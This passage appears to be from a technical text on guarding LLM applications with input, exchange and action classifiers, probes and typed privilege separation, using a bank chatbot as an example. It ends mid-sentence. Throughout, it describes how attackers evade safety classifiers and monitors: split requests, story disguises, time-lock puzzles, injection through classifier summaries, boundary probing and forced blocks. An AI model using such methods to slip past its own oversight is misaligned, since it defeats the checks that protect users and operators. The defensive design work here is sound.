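Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as a harmful goal $h$ that a user splits into requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ such that

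$$\{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h \quad \text{and} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". An isolated classifier computes $g(q_i, p)$ for each request separately, and "allow" is the correct verdict every time. A larger classifier or more training data would therefore not help. The developer has to give the classifier more of the conversation.

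The classifier can also be given the user's earlier messages without the system prompt, provided the assistant's replies are left out too. But this only partly solves the problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, as a judge of requests for help with cyberattacks. The model missed 8.6% of short attacks and 13.5% of conversations that started innocently and became malicious over several turns, even though it received the whole conversation. It also flagged about 20% of harmless conversations on security topics that developed in a similar way.

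A user can also spread the requests over several sessions or accounts, which leaves the classifier no history to use. Even a long history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a study of a coding agent that spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

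Choosing when to block is difficult too. After the first message the classifier has almost no evidence, and by the last, the harm may already have happened. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated conversations involving agents. In each harmful conversation, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. They then tested 17 monitor configurations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a random split attack had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless conversation. But every monitor did poorly at raising its first flag within the marked stretch.

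One model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools in all the split-request conversations, so monitors might do better or worse with other agents.

### Inputs longer than the classifier's window

Many main models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so splitting an input into windows can cause far more false alarms than in the four-window example earlier. An input of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs 196 of Prompt Guard 2's 512-token windows. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per window, again assuming independent errors, the share of harmless inputs of this length that the classifier flags is

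$$1 - 0.999^{196} \approx 0.18$$

or about 18%. With windows that overlap by half, there are 390 of them, and the share rises to 32%.

The developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per window to bring the figure for 196 windows down to 1%. A threshold that strict would also miss more attacks. Errors are probably not independent, because windows from the same document resemble each other. False alarms would then cluster in fewer documents, and the true figure would be below 18%.

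Scoring each window separately also brings back the problem of split requests, this time within a single message. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that several widely used guardrail models can miss a request in a very long input even though the main model recovers its meaning from the whole input.

The bank can avoid most of this by limiting customers' messages to 500 tokens, which is plenty for a question about a card fee. A service that summarises contracts can't do that, so it needs a classifier that can process the whole document at once, which costs more to run.

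### Disguised wording and unequal computing power

The pupil could instead present the assigned problem as a story about a farmer who wants to fence a field. All the information is now in one short message, but the classifier has to recognise the problem behind the story. A small model that classifies the message in one step may fail to do this, while a large model that reasons before answering succeeds.

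Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a difference in computing power can be enough to defeat a prompt filter. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles. A sender can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but nobody can read it without a set amount of computation. In one version, the reader has to square a number repeatedly, and extra processors don't help because each step requires the result of the one before.

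Let $t$ be the time needed to solve the puzzle, and let $T_g$ and $T_F$ be the running times of the classifier and the main model. If

$$T_g < t \leq T_F$$

the main model can recover the hidden message and the classifier cannot. The classifier can't simply block all puzzles either, because the construction hides the puzzle in the choice of words in an ordinary-looking prompt. If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally assume, then for some main models no much faster filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

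The theorem is proved only for some main models. The model in the proof solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside because the proof's designers built it to do so. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have seen other artificial-looking weaknesses lead to real thefts. The theorem doesn't show that anyone can attack a commercial chatbot this way, but it rules out a general guarantee for low-compute filters.

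The theorem also does not rule out a classifier with as much computing power as the main model. Ball and colleagues object that such a classifier would be as hard to trust as the main model. This objection is weaker when the classifier is isolated, because it can do little worse than return a wrong verdict. A more practical obstacle is that a classifier of that size could double the cost of every message.

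### What an input classifier adds to safety training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed measurements of what an input classifier contributes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a written "constitution" that lists forbidden and permitted topics.

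Anthropic paid outsiders, known as red-teamers, to try to break the system, and then ran a random sample of their prompts against four configurations:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training of the main model | About 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

An attack counted as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer. Even with no safeguards, only 16% of attacks succeeded, probably because the red-teamers had changed their questions heavily to get past the classifiers.

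The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past safety training. The output classifier then stopped three quarters of the rest, presumably including some whose purpose was clear only from the answer.

These results came from a prototype that refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, the bank would turn away about 4,400 of its 10,000 daily messages. A later version, with a longer list of permitted topics and a policy limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. The guarded system blocked over 95% of attacks of types that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for safety training alone.

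The comparison shows the value of checking the input, but it does not measure the effect of isolation, because it did not vary the information the classifier had about the application.

Anthropic's reports also differ on how well the first generation of classifiers resisted jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a later summary, mentions one found in a bug bounty programme.

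### Judging the reply together with the message

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack on the first-generation system. In one, the user scatters the parts of a request through a long, otherwise harmless input, and the input classifier does not recognise the request. In the other, the user gets the main model to disguise its answer. The output classifier receives only the answer, so it may be unable to tell what the answer is about.

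In the homework helper, the second kind works because the classifier also has the pupil's story. It can detect that "The farmer needs 24 metres of fence", which is harmless on its own, answers a geometry problem.

These disguises make the main model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this type reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

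Their solution is an exchange classifier, which replaces both of the earlier ones. It first judges the user's message by itself, as an input classifier does. Then, as the main model writes, it judges the reply so far together with the message, one batch of tokens at a time:

$$c_t = g(u, r_{1:t}, p)$$

Here $r_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the reply. The application stops the reply as soon as the classifier returns "block". The classifier needed no special training, because Anthropic's ordinary input classifier also worked well on exchanges.

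A check that runs during the reply can act too late. In tests of the first-generation output classifier, Sharma and colleagues found that in 1.17% of attempted jailbreaks, harmful information got out before the classifier blocked the reply.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, since it used a larger model on the replies. Cunningham and colleagues then built two cheaper systems, which also judge exchanges, and had red-teamers attack all four. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

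| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Per query, red-teamers found fewer than half as many vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the separate pair. But they found only 15 vulnerabilities in total, across 921,000 queries. If the two systems were equally strong and the vulnerabilities fell at random among the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

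Pooling all three systems that judge exchanges gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a split that favourable only 4% to 5% of the time. However, the last two systems also used newer models, and their red-teamers had partly different questions and a different pay scheme.

The separate classifiers also protected a different main model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) than the exchange classifier did (Claude Opus 4). Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work found that the strength of the classifier largely determines the strength of the whole system. But a different main model may refuse more attacks on its own or follow a complicated disguise better, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the classifier's.

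Pramod and colleagues report an even larger advantage for judging what the main model does. When an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's output, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, barely better than guessing. The test favours monitors that judge actions, though, because in the conversations labelled harmless, the agent had received the same planted instructions and refused them. An input classifier that blocked those conversations would have correctly detected the planted instructions, but the benchmark would count a false alarm.

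### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one flags. The application does not refuse an exchange because of the first flag alone, so the first stage can afford many false alarms. If the two stages cost $k_1$ and $k_2$ per exchange, and a share $e$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$K = k_1 + e\,k_2$$

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If the second model's compute per request, $k_2$, is 1, the cascade's total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, less than half of what running the second model on everything would take. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

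A cascade catches fewer attacks than its second stage would on its own, because that stage never receives what the first one misses. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of attacks, and the second lets through a share $m_2$ of those it receives, the cascade misses

$$m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

With $m_1$ at 2% and $m_2$ at 5%, the cascade misses 6.9% of attacks. By contrast, either the encoder or the judge suggested for the bank in the previous section can block a message on its own. With the same miss rates and independent errors, that pair would miss only 0.1%, but it would also block every harmless message that either one wrongly flagged. To reduce the cascade's misses, Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

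### Activation probes

Anthropic's cheapest system replaces the first-stage model with an activation probe. Activations are the internal numbers that a language model computes for each token as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In its simplest form, it multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up:

$$z_t = w^\top \phi_t + b$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ come from training, and a higher $z_t$ means the exchange looks more harmful. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A much smaller separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token.

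Training a probe to work during a reply is difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token in such an exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Anthropic therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe already scored as most likely to be harmful. It also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

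In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination works well because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, more so than two separate classifiers do.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At the bank's volume, that would be five messages a day, although a bank would need a different policy. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the first-generation system in the table above refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from exchange classifiers or probes.

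Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants in the bounty programme had also failed to find a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage cascade. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a clean result depends heavily on who does the testing.

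Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal numbers than over its output. Google's results are mixed. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. But the probe missed 42.5% of the prompts that another model had rewritten as stories to disguise them, compared with 20.7% for Flash, and 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. Google's probes check only the input and are designed to detect cyberattacks rather than weapons, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable.

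Long inputs cause the same trouble for probes as for windows. Kramár and colleagues trained several probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with large amounts of code. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
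| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the signal from a short attack in a long input. Taking the highest score avoids this, but gives a harmless input more chances to trigger a false alarm, as the 196 windows did. A larger version of the third probe flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The fourth probe is a compromise, and Google selected it for further tests. Training a probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

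Google also tested a cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. The cascade made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### What a probe on the main model can draw on

A probe is cheap because the main model has already processed the text, but the main model did so with the system prompt in its context. In these models, the activations at each token can depend on every token before it. The system prompt normally comes first, so the activations for the user's message and for the reply can all carry information about it. The probe's verdict is therefore

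$$c_t = h\big(\phi_t(s \,\|\, u \,\|\, r_{1:t})\big)$$

where $h$ is the probe with its threshold. This verdict depends on $s$, through the activations, so non-interference no longer holds.

A probe probably leaks little about the system prompt, because it outputs only a number. One trained to detect weapons requests would presumably reveal very little about a bank's refund rule. But the bank would have to test this, whereas an isolated classifier cannot leak the rule because it never sees the system prompt.

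A probe also gives weaker protection against a hostile system prompt. It doesn't follow instructions, but the prompt would still change the activations that the probe uses, and some prompts might lower its scores. This effect could be useful to an honest developer if it helped the probe avoid mistakes that come from not knowing the application's rules, but the probe would need training for that.

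An exchange classifier falls between the two designs, because information about the system prompt can reach it only through the main model's reply. If $R$ is the reply, then

$$I(C;S \mid U) \leq I(R;S \mid U)$$

so the verdicts reveal no more about the system prompt than the reply does. However, the user may never see a blocked reply, and the verdict, or a written explanation of it, can then reveal something about that reply.

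A developer could keep a probe isolated by running the main model a second time on the user's message alone and taking the activations from that run. The system prompt would then have no effect on the probe's verdict. But the second run would use up most of the computation that a probe saves, and the probe could no longer use the main model's reply.

A bank that rents its main model through an online service usually can't do any of this, because the service doesn't give customers the activations. The provider has to run the probe. The bank can still put its own isolated classifier in front of the main model, and that classifier can stop a message before any model has processed it together with the refund rule.

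## Attacks that travel through the classifier's output

An isolated classifier receives very little from the application, but it still returns an output. A hostile user has some influence over that output because the user writes the text being classified. This influence matters if the application passes the output to the main model, shows it to the user, or has to wait for it.

### Words that gain authority

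Suppose the bank wants its classifier to return a one-sentence summary of each message along with the verdict, so that the main model has a quick description of what the customer wants. The classifier now produces a verdict $c$ and a text $e$:

$$(c, e) = g(u, p)$$

If the verdict is "allow", the application gives the main model the summary as well as the message:

$$r = F(s \,\|\, e \,\|\, u)$$

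The bank's software produced $e$, so a developer will probably place it with the system prompt, under a heading such as "screening result". Models are trained to give that part of the sequence priority over the user's messages. If a customer types that the bank has already approved her refund, the main model has reason to doubt the claim, but if the classifier's summary repeats it, the main model receives it as a statement from the bank.

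This can happen even when the classifier doesn't obey a hidden instruction, if its otherwise accurate summary leaves out the words "the customer says."

A written explanation of the verdict carries the same risk if the main model receives it. A rewritten request $u'$ carries less risk, provided it replaces the original and the main model computes $F(s \,\|\, u')$. The text then has only the authority of a user's message. The risk returns if a later step skips a check on the rewrite because a guardrail produced it.

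### A guard that rewrites requests

Deep research systems are agents that plan a search, collect web sources and write a long report. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which checks the user's query, the plan, the sources and the finished report. The query guard assigns each query one of ten categories and a severity. At severity 3, which covers requests for help with crime, the system stops. At severity 1 or 2, which covers faults such as bad formatting or private data, a language model rewrites the query and the system continues with the new version. The guard's policy specifies a "minimally revised input" that keeps the user's intent and adds no outside content.

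A guard that rewrites queries can let through requests that a simpler classifier would have to refuse. If a query contains someone's phone number, for example, the guard can remove the number and let the research go ahead. In a system built on OpenAI's o4-mini, adding only the input guard raised the defence success rate from 32.4% to 45.1% and cut wrongful refusals from 13.7% to 6.4%. The experiment did not separate rewriting from blocking, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from rewriting.

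Huang and colleagues report no attack on the rewriting step, but their design lets a user's text influence the words that the guard passes to the planning stage. The rule against adding content is an instruction in the guard's prompt, so it works only if the model follows it. The guard also uses similar past cases to judge new queries, so one wrong verdict could affect later ones.

When the guard's classification is uncertain, a person is asked to confirm the category and can mark the query as safe. The paper calls this person the user in some places and a reviewer in others. A public chatbot would need a reviewer, because a hostile user would approve their own query.

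### Structured text is still text

A developer might try to make a summary safer by dividing it into named fields. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this on an open-source agent platform. One agent read incoming emails and wrote summaries in JSON, a common format for structured data, with fields for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. A second agent received only the summary and could send email. They used 649 malicious emails that had all succeeded against a single agent doing both jobs:

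| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 |
| One agent that first writes a JSON summary | 92 |
| Two agents, ordinary summary | 2 |
| Two agents, JSON summary | 0 |

Most of the protection came from splitting the agents. Even in the last design, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries, because the body summary was still free text. The attacks failed because the second agent didn't act on the injected content that reached it. Cheng and Tsao did not test emails written to survive summarization.

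They also wrote ordinary code to check the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool commands and well-known injection phrases. In the experiment, the code only recorded matches. It would be useful as an alarm, but an attacker could write a misleading summary that contains none of these.

The bank does not get the benefit of splitting the agents, because its main model still receives the customer's original message. The 63.7% figure is more relevant, since it suggests that asking a model to summarize text is a poor way to remove hostile content.

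### Type-directed privilege separation

In the approach of Jacob and colleagues, as in the dual LLM pattern, a quarantined agent processes untrusted text and a privileged agent chooses actions. The quarantined agent can send the privileged agent no free text, only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers, and choices from a list. The developer writes the list in advance and checks that every item is harmless. None of these types can hold an instruction that an attacker has composed.

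The process has three steps:

1. The developer writes a schema, which names each field and its type.
2. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields. The model provider's software enforces the schema.
3. The privileged agent receives the completed fields and acts on them.

One way to enforce a schema is constrained decoding. A language model normally picks each token from its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding removes every token that could not lead to a valid output. If the schema allows only "true" or "false", the model cannot write anything else, whatever its input contains.

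An output can contain several fields, or an array, which is a list of values of one type. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short because an attacker could encode text as a long series of numbers.

They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version:

| Agent | What the privileged agent receives | Tasks completed: ordinary, typed | Attacks that succeeded: ordinary, typed |
|---|---|---|---|
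| Online shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | A list of suggested time slots | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Software bug fixing | The kind of bug and the suspected files and lines | 68.3%, 45% | 98.9%, 0% |

The shopping agent had to find a product that matched a customer's request. The attacker planted text in a review to stop the agent from buying that product. In the typed version, the quarantined agent reduced each review to two numbers from 0 to 10, one for its support for the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent then used the median of each.

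The calendar agent had to arrange a meeting by email, and the other person tried to get it to reveal the user's private appointments. The typed version converted the other person's emails into a list of hourly slots, and a separate model that never received those emails wrote the replies.

Bug fixing was much harder to fit into types. The quarantined agent studies the bug report and returns a category, an estimate of the difficulty and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planner that never sees the report then writes three repair plans. A judge that sees the report picks one but returns only the plan's number. The agent that makes the repair gets the chosen plan and the typed description of the bug.

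The typed version fixed 81 of 180 bugs, compared with 123 for the ordinary one. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the schema leaving out the explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair. Designing a good schema also took considerable testing. *Twin Agent* (2026), a later paper on agent design, also warns that restricted data types and similar measures can make agents much less useful.

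The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the experiments mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. Each agent faced only one fixed attack text, so the three rates for the ordinary agents are weak evidence of how those agents would do against a more inventive attacker.

An input classifier avoids most of the drop in completed tasks that typed output can cause, because the bank's main model also has the customer's original message. But typed output also protects the bank less here. It keeps injected text out of the classifier's answer, but the main model can still read that text in the original message.

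### How much each output can carry

The types differ in how much an attacker could put into them. If an output has $n$ possible values, one call can carry at most

$$K = \log_2 n \ \text{ bits}$$

A free text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ has $V^L$ possible values, so its limit is $L \log_2 V$. The table gives some examples:

| Output | Possible values | Most it can carry per call |
|---|---|---|
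| "Allow" or "block" | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | About 6.7 bits |
| The category and the score together | 808 | About 9.7 bits |
| 200 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 | $100{,}000^{200}$ | About 3,300 bits |

The last figure is an upper limit. Ordinary English carries far less information, because most sequences of 200 tokens are nonsense, but even a tenth of that limit would be more than thirty times what the category and score can carry.

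The capacity of typed fields also adds up. In a project with 2,000 files of at most 1,000 lines, a file number carries about 11 bits and two line numbers carry about 20. The bug-fixing schema also gives each place in the code one of eight roles, which adds 3 bits. Ten such places could carry about 340 bits, enough for 42 characters of text at eight bits each. A whole-number field with no upper limit can carry any amount of data, so a developer should fix its range as well as its type.

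*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent called FIDES, whose rules account for how much information a piece of data can carry. Every piece of data has a label that records whether its source is trusted, who may read it and what type it has. True-or-false answers are the lowest type, followed by choices from a list and then free text. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. The policy may let a true-or-false answer from an untrusted web page influence a payment but exclude a sentence from the same page, because the true-or-false answer carries at most one bit.

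### A false value of the right type

Even a one-bit output can do a lot of harm, because one bit is enough for a false "allow". The output's capacity measures how much information an attacker can send through it, but the damage depends on what the application does with each value.

Suppose the bank's classifier returns one of eight categories, and ordinary code makes the refund tool available only in conversations classified as "fee dispute". The category is only three bits, so it can't carry an injected instruction to the main model. But an attacker who gets an unrelated message classified as a fee dispute gains access to the refund tool.

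Jacob and colleagues accept this limit. An attacker could get the quarantined agent to return irrelevant or misleading values. They regard this as deception and treat it separately from prompt injection. Their shopping agent has some protection because it uses a median, which one false score among many hardly moves, although a group of fake reviewers could shift it.

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) examined models choosing from a fixed set of options. It found that injected text seldom made a model choose the attacker's option, but did so slightly more often when the attacker could see the model's scores.

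The security analysis of OpenSSH assumed that an attacker fully controls the unprivileged process, and the bank can make the same assumption about its classifier. For each value on the list, a developer asks what would happen if an attacker had chosen it. If "fee dispute" leads to a tool that can send money, something else, such as the payment system's yearly limit, has to cap the amount. "Allow" passes this test only if the main model and its tools would be tolerably safe without a classifier.

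Defining what a value means before any model reads the untrusted text also helps. In *SPA* (2026), a more recent agent design, the planner must use only trusted information to write down why it needs an answer and what the result will mean. A quarantined model then supplies the value. An attacker can still make the value false, but can't change the question it answers.

Typed output doesn't have to prevent a judge from reasoning before it decides. The bank can let it write its reasoning first and have ordinary code discard everything except the verdict. Staff may want the reasoning when a customer complains about a wrongful block. The bank can keep it in a log for people to read, as long as nobody later gives that log to a language model that has tools. (Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does return the reasons for a denied action to its main model.)

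### Learning the rule from verdicts

An outsider can learn how an isolated classifier decides by observing its verdicts, although these reveal nothing about the system prompt. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that an outsider can closely imitate a commercial guardrail from its visible behaviour for less than $85.

The bank's policy contains nothing confidential, so the imitation does little harm by itself. But it lets an attacker test messages on a private computer, where the bank cannot notice the failures, and then send only the ones that look promising.

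Someone rewording a message to get it past the classifier learns more from a visible score than from a verdict of "allow" or "block". With a score from 0 to 100, they can see after almost every attempt whether the last change helped, whereas with only a verdict they learn nothing until it changes.

How an application handles doubtful messages also matters. The bank's classifier might abstain when it is unsure, and the bank would then tell the customer that a member of staff will reply. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, finds that when a classifier should abstain depends on what the attacker already knows.

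Some attackers know the classifier's rule and adjust a message until it just crosses the boundary between "block" and "allow". Abstaining near the boundary works best against them, because the classifier then sends their messages to a person. But it is the worst choice against attackers who are still looking for the boundary, because they can infer from each abstention that they are close. The alternative is to abstain at a fixed rate, regardless of how close a message is to the boundary.

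Gaikwad calculates how many queries an attacker needs to reconstruct the boundary with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the family of possible rules, which is the largest number of items that those rules can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, the number of queries grows as

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ with a fixed rate}, \qquad d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ near the boundary}$$

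With $d = 10$, an error of 1%, and logarithms to base 2, these expressions come to 1,000 and about 66. A language model classifier is far more complicated than a family with $d = 10$, so the bank should look at the gap between these numbers rather than take either one literally.

Gaikwad also tested attackers who received, with each verdict, an example that gets the opposite verdict. On seven classification tasks, these attackers found the boundary with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used only verdicts. A guard that shows users how to reword a blocked message so that it passes would give attackers similar help.

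An operator can look for people who probe the classifier. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes methods that compare each query with earlier ones and flag close matches. These methods may also flag a harmless series, such as still images from a security camera. The bank would have a similar problem if it raised its overdraft fee and hundreds of customers sent nearly the same question that day.

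Another method counts how often an account sends queries that the classifier scores as almost equally likely to belong to two classes. But an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts, and an attacker whose queries are already this close to the boundary between the classes may be about to succeed.

### Forced blocks and slow verdicts

An attacker can use an input classifier to block someone else's message if that message includes text the attacker wrote. For example, when a customer pastes in an email from a shop to dispute a charge, the classifier judges the shop's words along with hers. A dishonest shop that wants to stop the dispute could write its email to trigger the classifier. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit a safeguard's false positives to deny service to legitimate users.

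Some design choices make a forced block last longer. If the classifier receives the customer's earlier messages, one flagged passage can cause it to block every later message in the conversation. The customer can avoid this by starting a new conversation, but she may not think to do so. If the bank locks an account after several blocks, anyone who can cause blocks in that account can lock its owner out. The bank should therefore let an automatic verdict block a message or end a conversation, but have a person decide whether to lock an account.

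An attacker can also try to slow the classifier down. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile content can make a guardrail that reasons at length take many times longer to respond, which also delays other agents that share it.

The three types of classifier differ considerably in how much a message can slow them down. An encoder performs a fixed amount of computation for each window of text, so only a longer message can make it slower. The running time of a fine-tuned model that writes a single word is nearly as predictable. A judge that reasons before it answers has no inherent limit on how long it reasons.

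Suppose the bank's judge normally takes two seconds per message, so its 10,000 daily messages need 20,000 seconds of processing. If 100 of them took 100 times as long, they would add 19,800 seconds and almost double the load. With a limit of four seconds per message, they would add only 200 seconds, but the judge would have no verdict on them, and the application would need a rule for handling them.

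### What the remedies cost

No single measure covers all of these routes:

| Remedy | What it prevents or limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code acts on a typed verdict, and the main model never receives the classifier's words | Injected text in an explanation, summary or rewrite | The main model can't take the classifier's doubts into account |
| One fixed message for every block | Learning which rule a message broke | Honest customers don't know what to change |
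| Hidden scores | Learning whether a rewording helped | Outside developers can't choose their own thresholds |
| A limit on messages or blocks per account | Slow probing, and overloading the classifier | Some honest customers reach the limit |
| A time limit for each verdict | Overloading the classifier with slow messages | Some difficult messages get no verdict |

The first remedy is for the code to accept only output that exactly matches a valid verdict and to treat anything else as a failure. This is the easiest remedy to implement and the only one that completely blocks the attack it addresses. If the code instead searches the classifier's output for the word "allow", it will also find that word in a sentence explaining why the bank should not allow something.

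The bank can recover much of what the main model loses. For a message with a middling score, the code can run the main model without the refund tool. The score then limits what the main model can do, without the classifier having to pass it any text.

A fixed message still reveals the classifier's verdict, because customers can tell it from a real answer. The application could hide the verdict by sending a substitute answer, as PromptKeeper does, but an honest customer would then have no sign that a filter had intervened. For the bank, a fixed message with a telephone number is probably better, even though an attacker learns a little more from it.

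How well a message limit works depends on how easily people can get more accounts. At 50 messages a day, someone who needs to send 1,000 would take 20 days with one account or one day with 20. The limit would be a real obstacle on a bank's chatbot, where opening 20 accounts means passing 20 identity checks, but it would hardly matter on a free chatbot that asks only for an email address.

Counting blocks instead of messages inconveniences fewer people. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a customer who sends ten of them has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of three or more wrongful blocks. In practice the risk is higher, because customers usually rephrase a blocked question, and the classifier may well block the new version for the same reason.

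### When no verdict arrives

When the classifier crashes, times out or returns invalid output, allowing the message may let an attack through, but blocking it may turn away an honest customer. Zhou and colleagues describe this dilemma for limits on a guardrail's output.

Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the classifier misses when it works, and $f$ the share of attacks on which the attacker can make it fail. The share that reach the main model is

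$$f + (1-f)\,m \ \text{ if failures allow}, \qquad (1-f)\,m \ \text{ if failures block}$$

With $m$ at 5% and $f$ at 50%, that is 52.5% if the system allows inputs on failure and 2.5% if it blocks them. An attacker who can cause failures therefore gains a lot in the first case but nothing in the second, unless the aim is to shut the service down.

Accidental failures are a reason to let messages through when the classifier fails. If the classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, blocking on failure would stop an average of 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily messages. Most of the blocked messages would fall in a single outage, during which the assistant would refuse everyone.

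The bank can treat the two kinds of failure differently. If the classifier fails on only one message, the message itself probably caused the failure, and the application should block it, perhaps after one retry. If the classifier fails on every message, the cause is more likely to be a broken server, although an attacker could have overloaded it. The application could then keep answering questions about cards and opening hours but withhold the refund tool until the classifier is back. An attacker who brought the classifier down could talk to the main model unscreened, and the model might disclose the refund rule, but the attacker could not get it to send a refund.

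## Action checkers in agents that never read untrusted content

An agent that browses the web or edits code usually works for a user who means well. The hostile text arrives later, in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while it works. An input classifier that checks only the user's message would correctly allow the request, because it is harmless.

Some agents therefore have an action checker, a separate model that judges each action the agent proposes before the software carries it out. The checker receives the user's request and the proposed action, but the application withholds the pages and files that the agent has read. Let $d$ be that untrusted content and $a$ the proposed action. The main model and the checker compute

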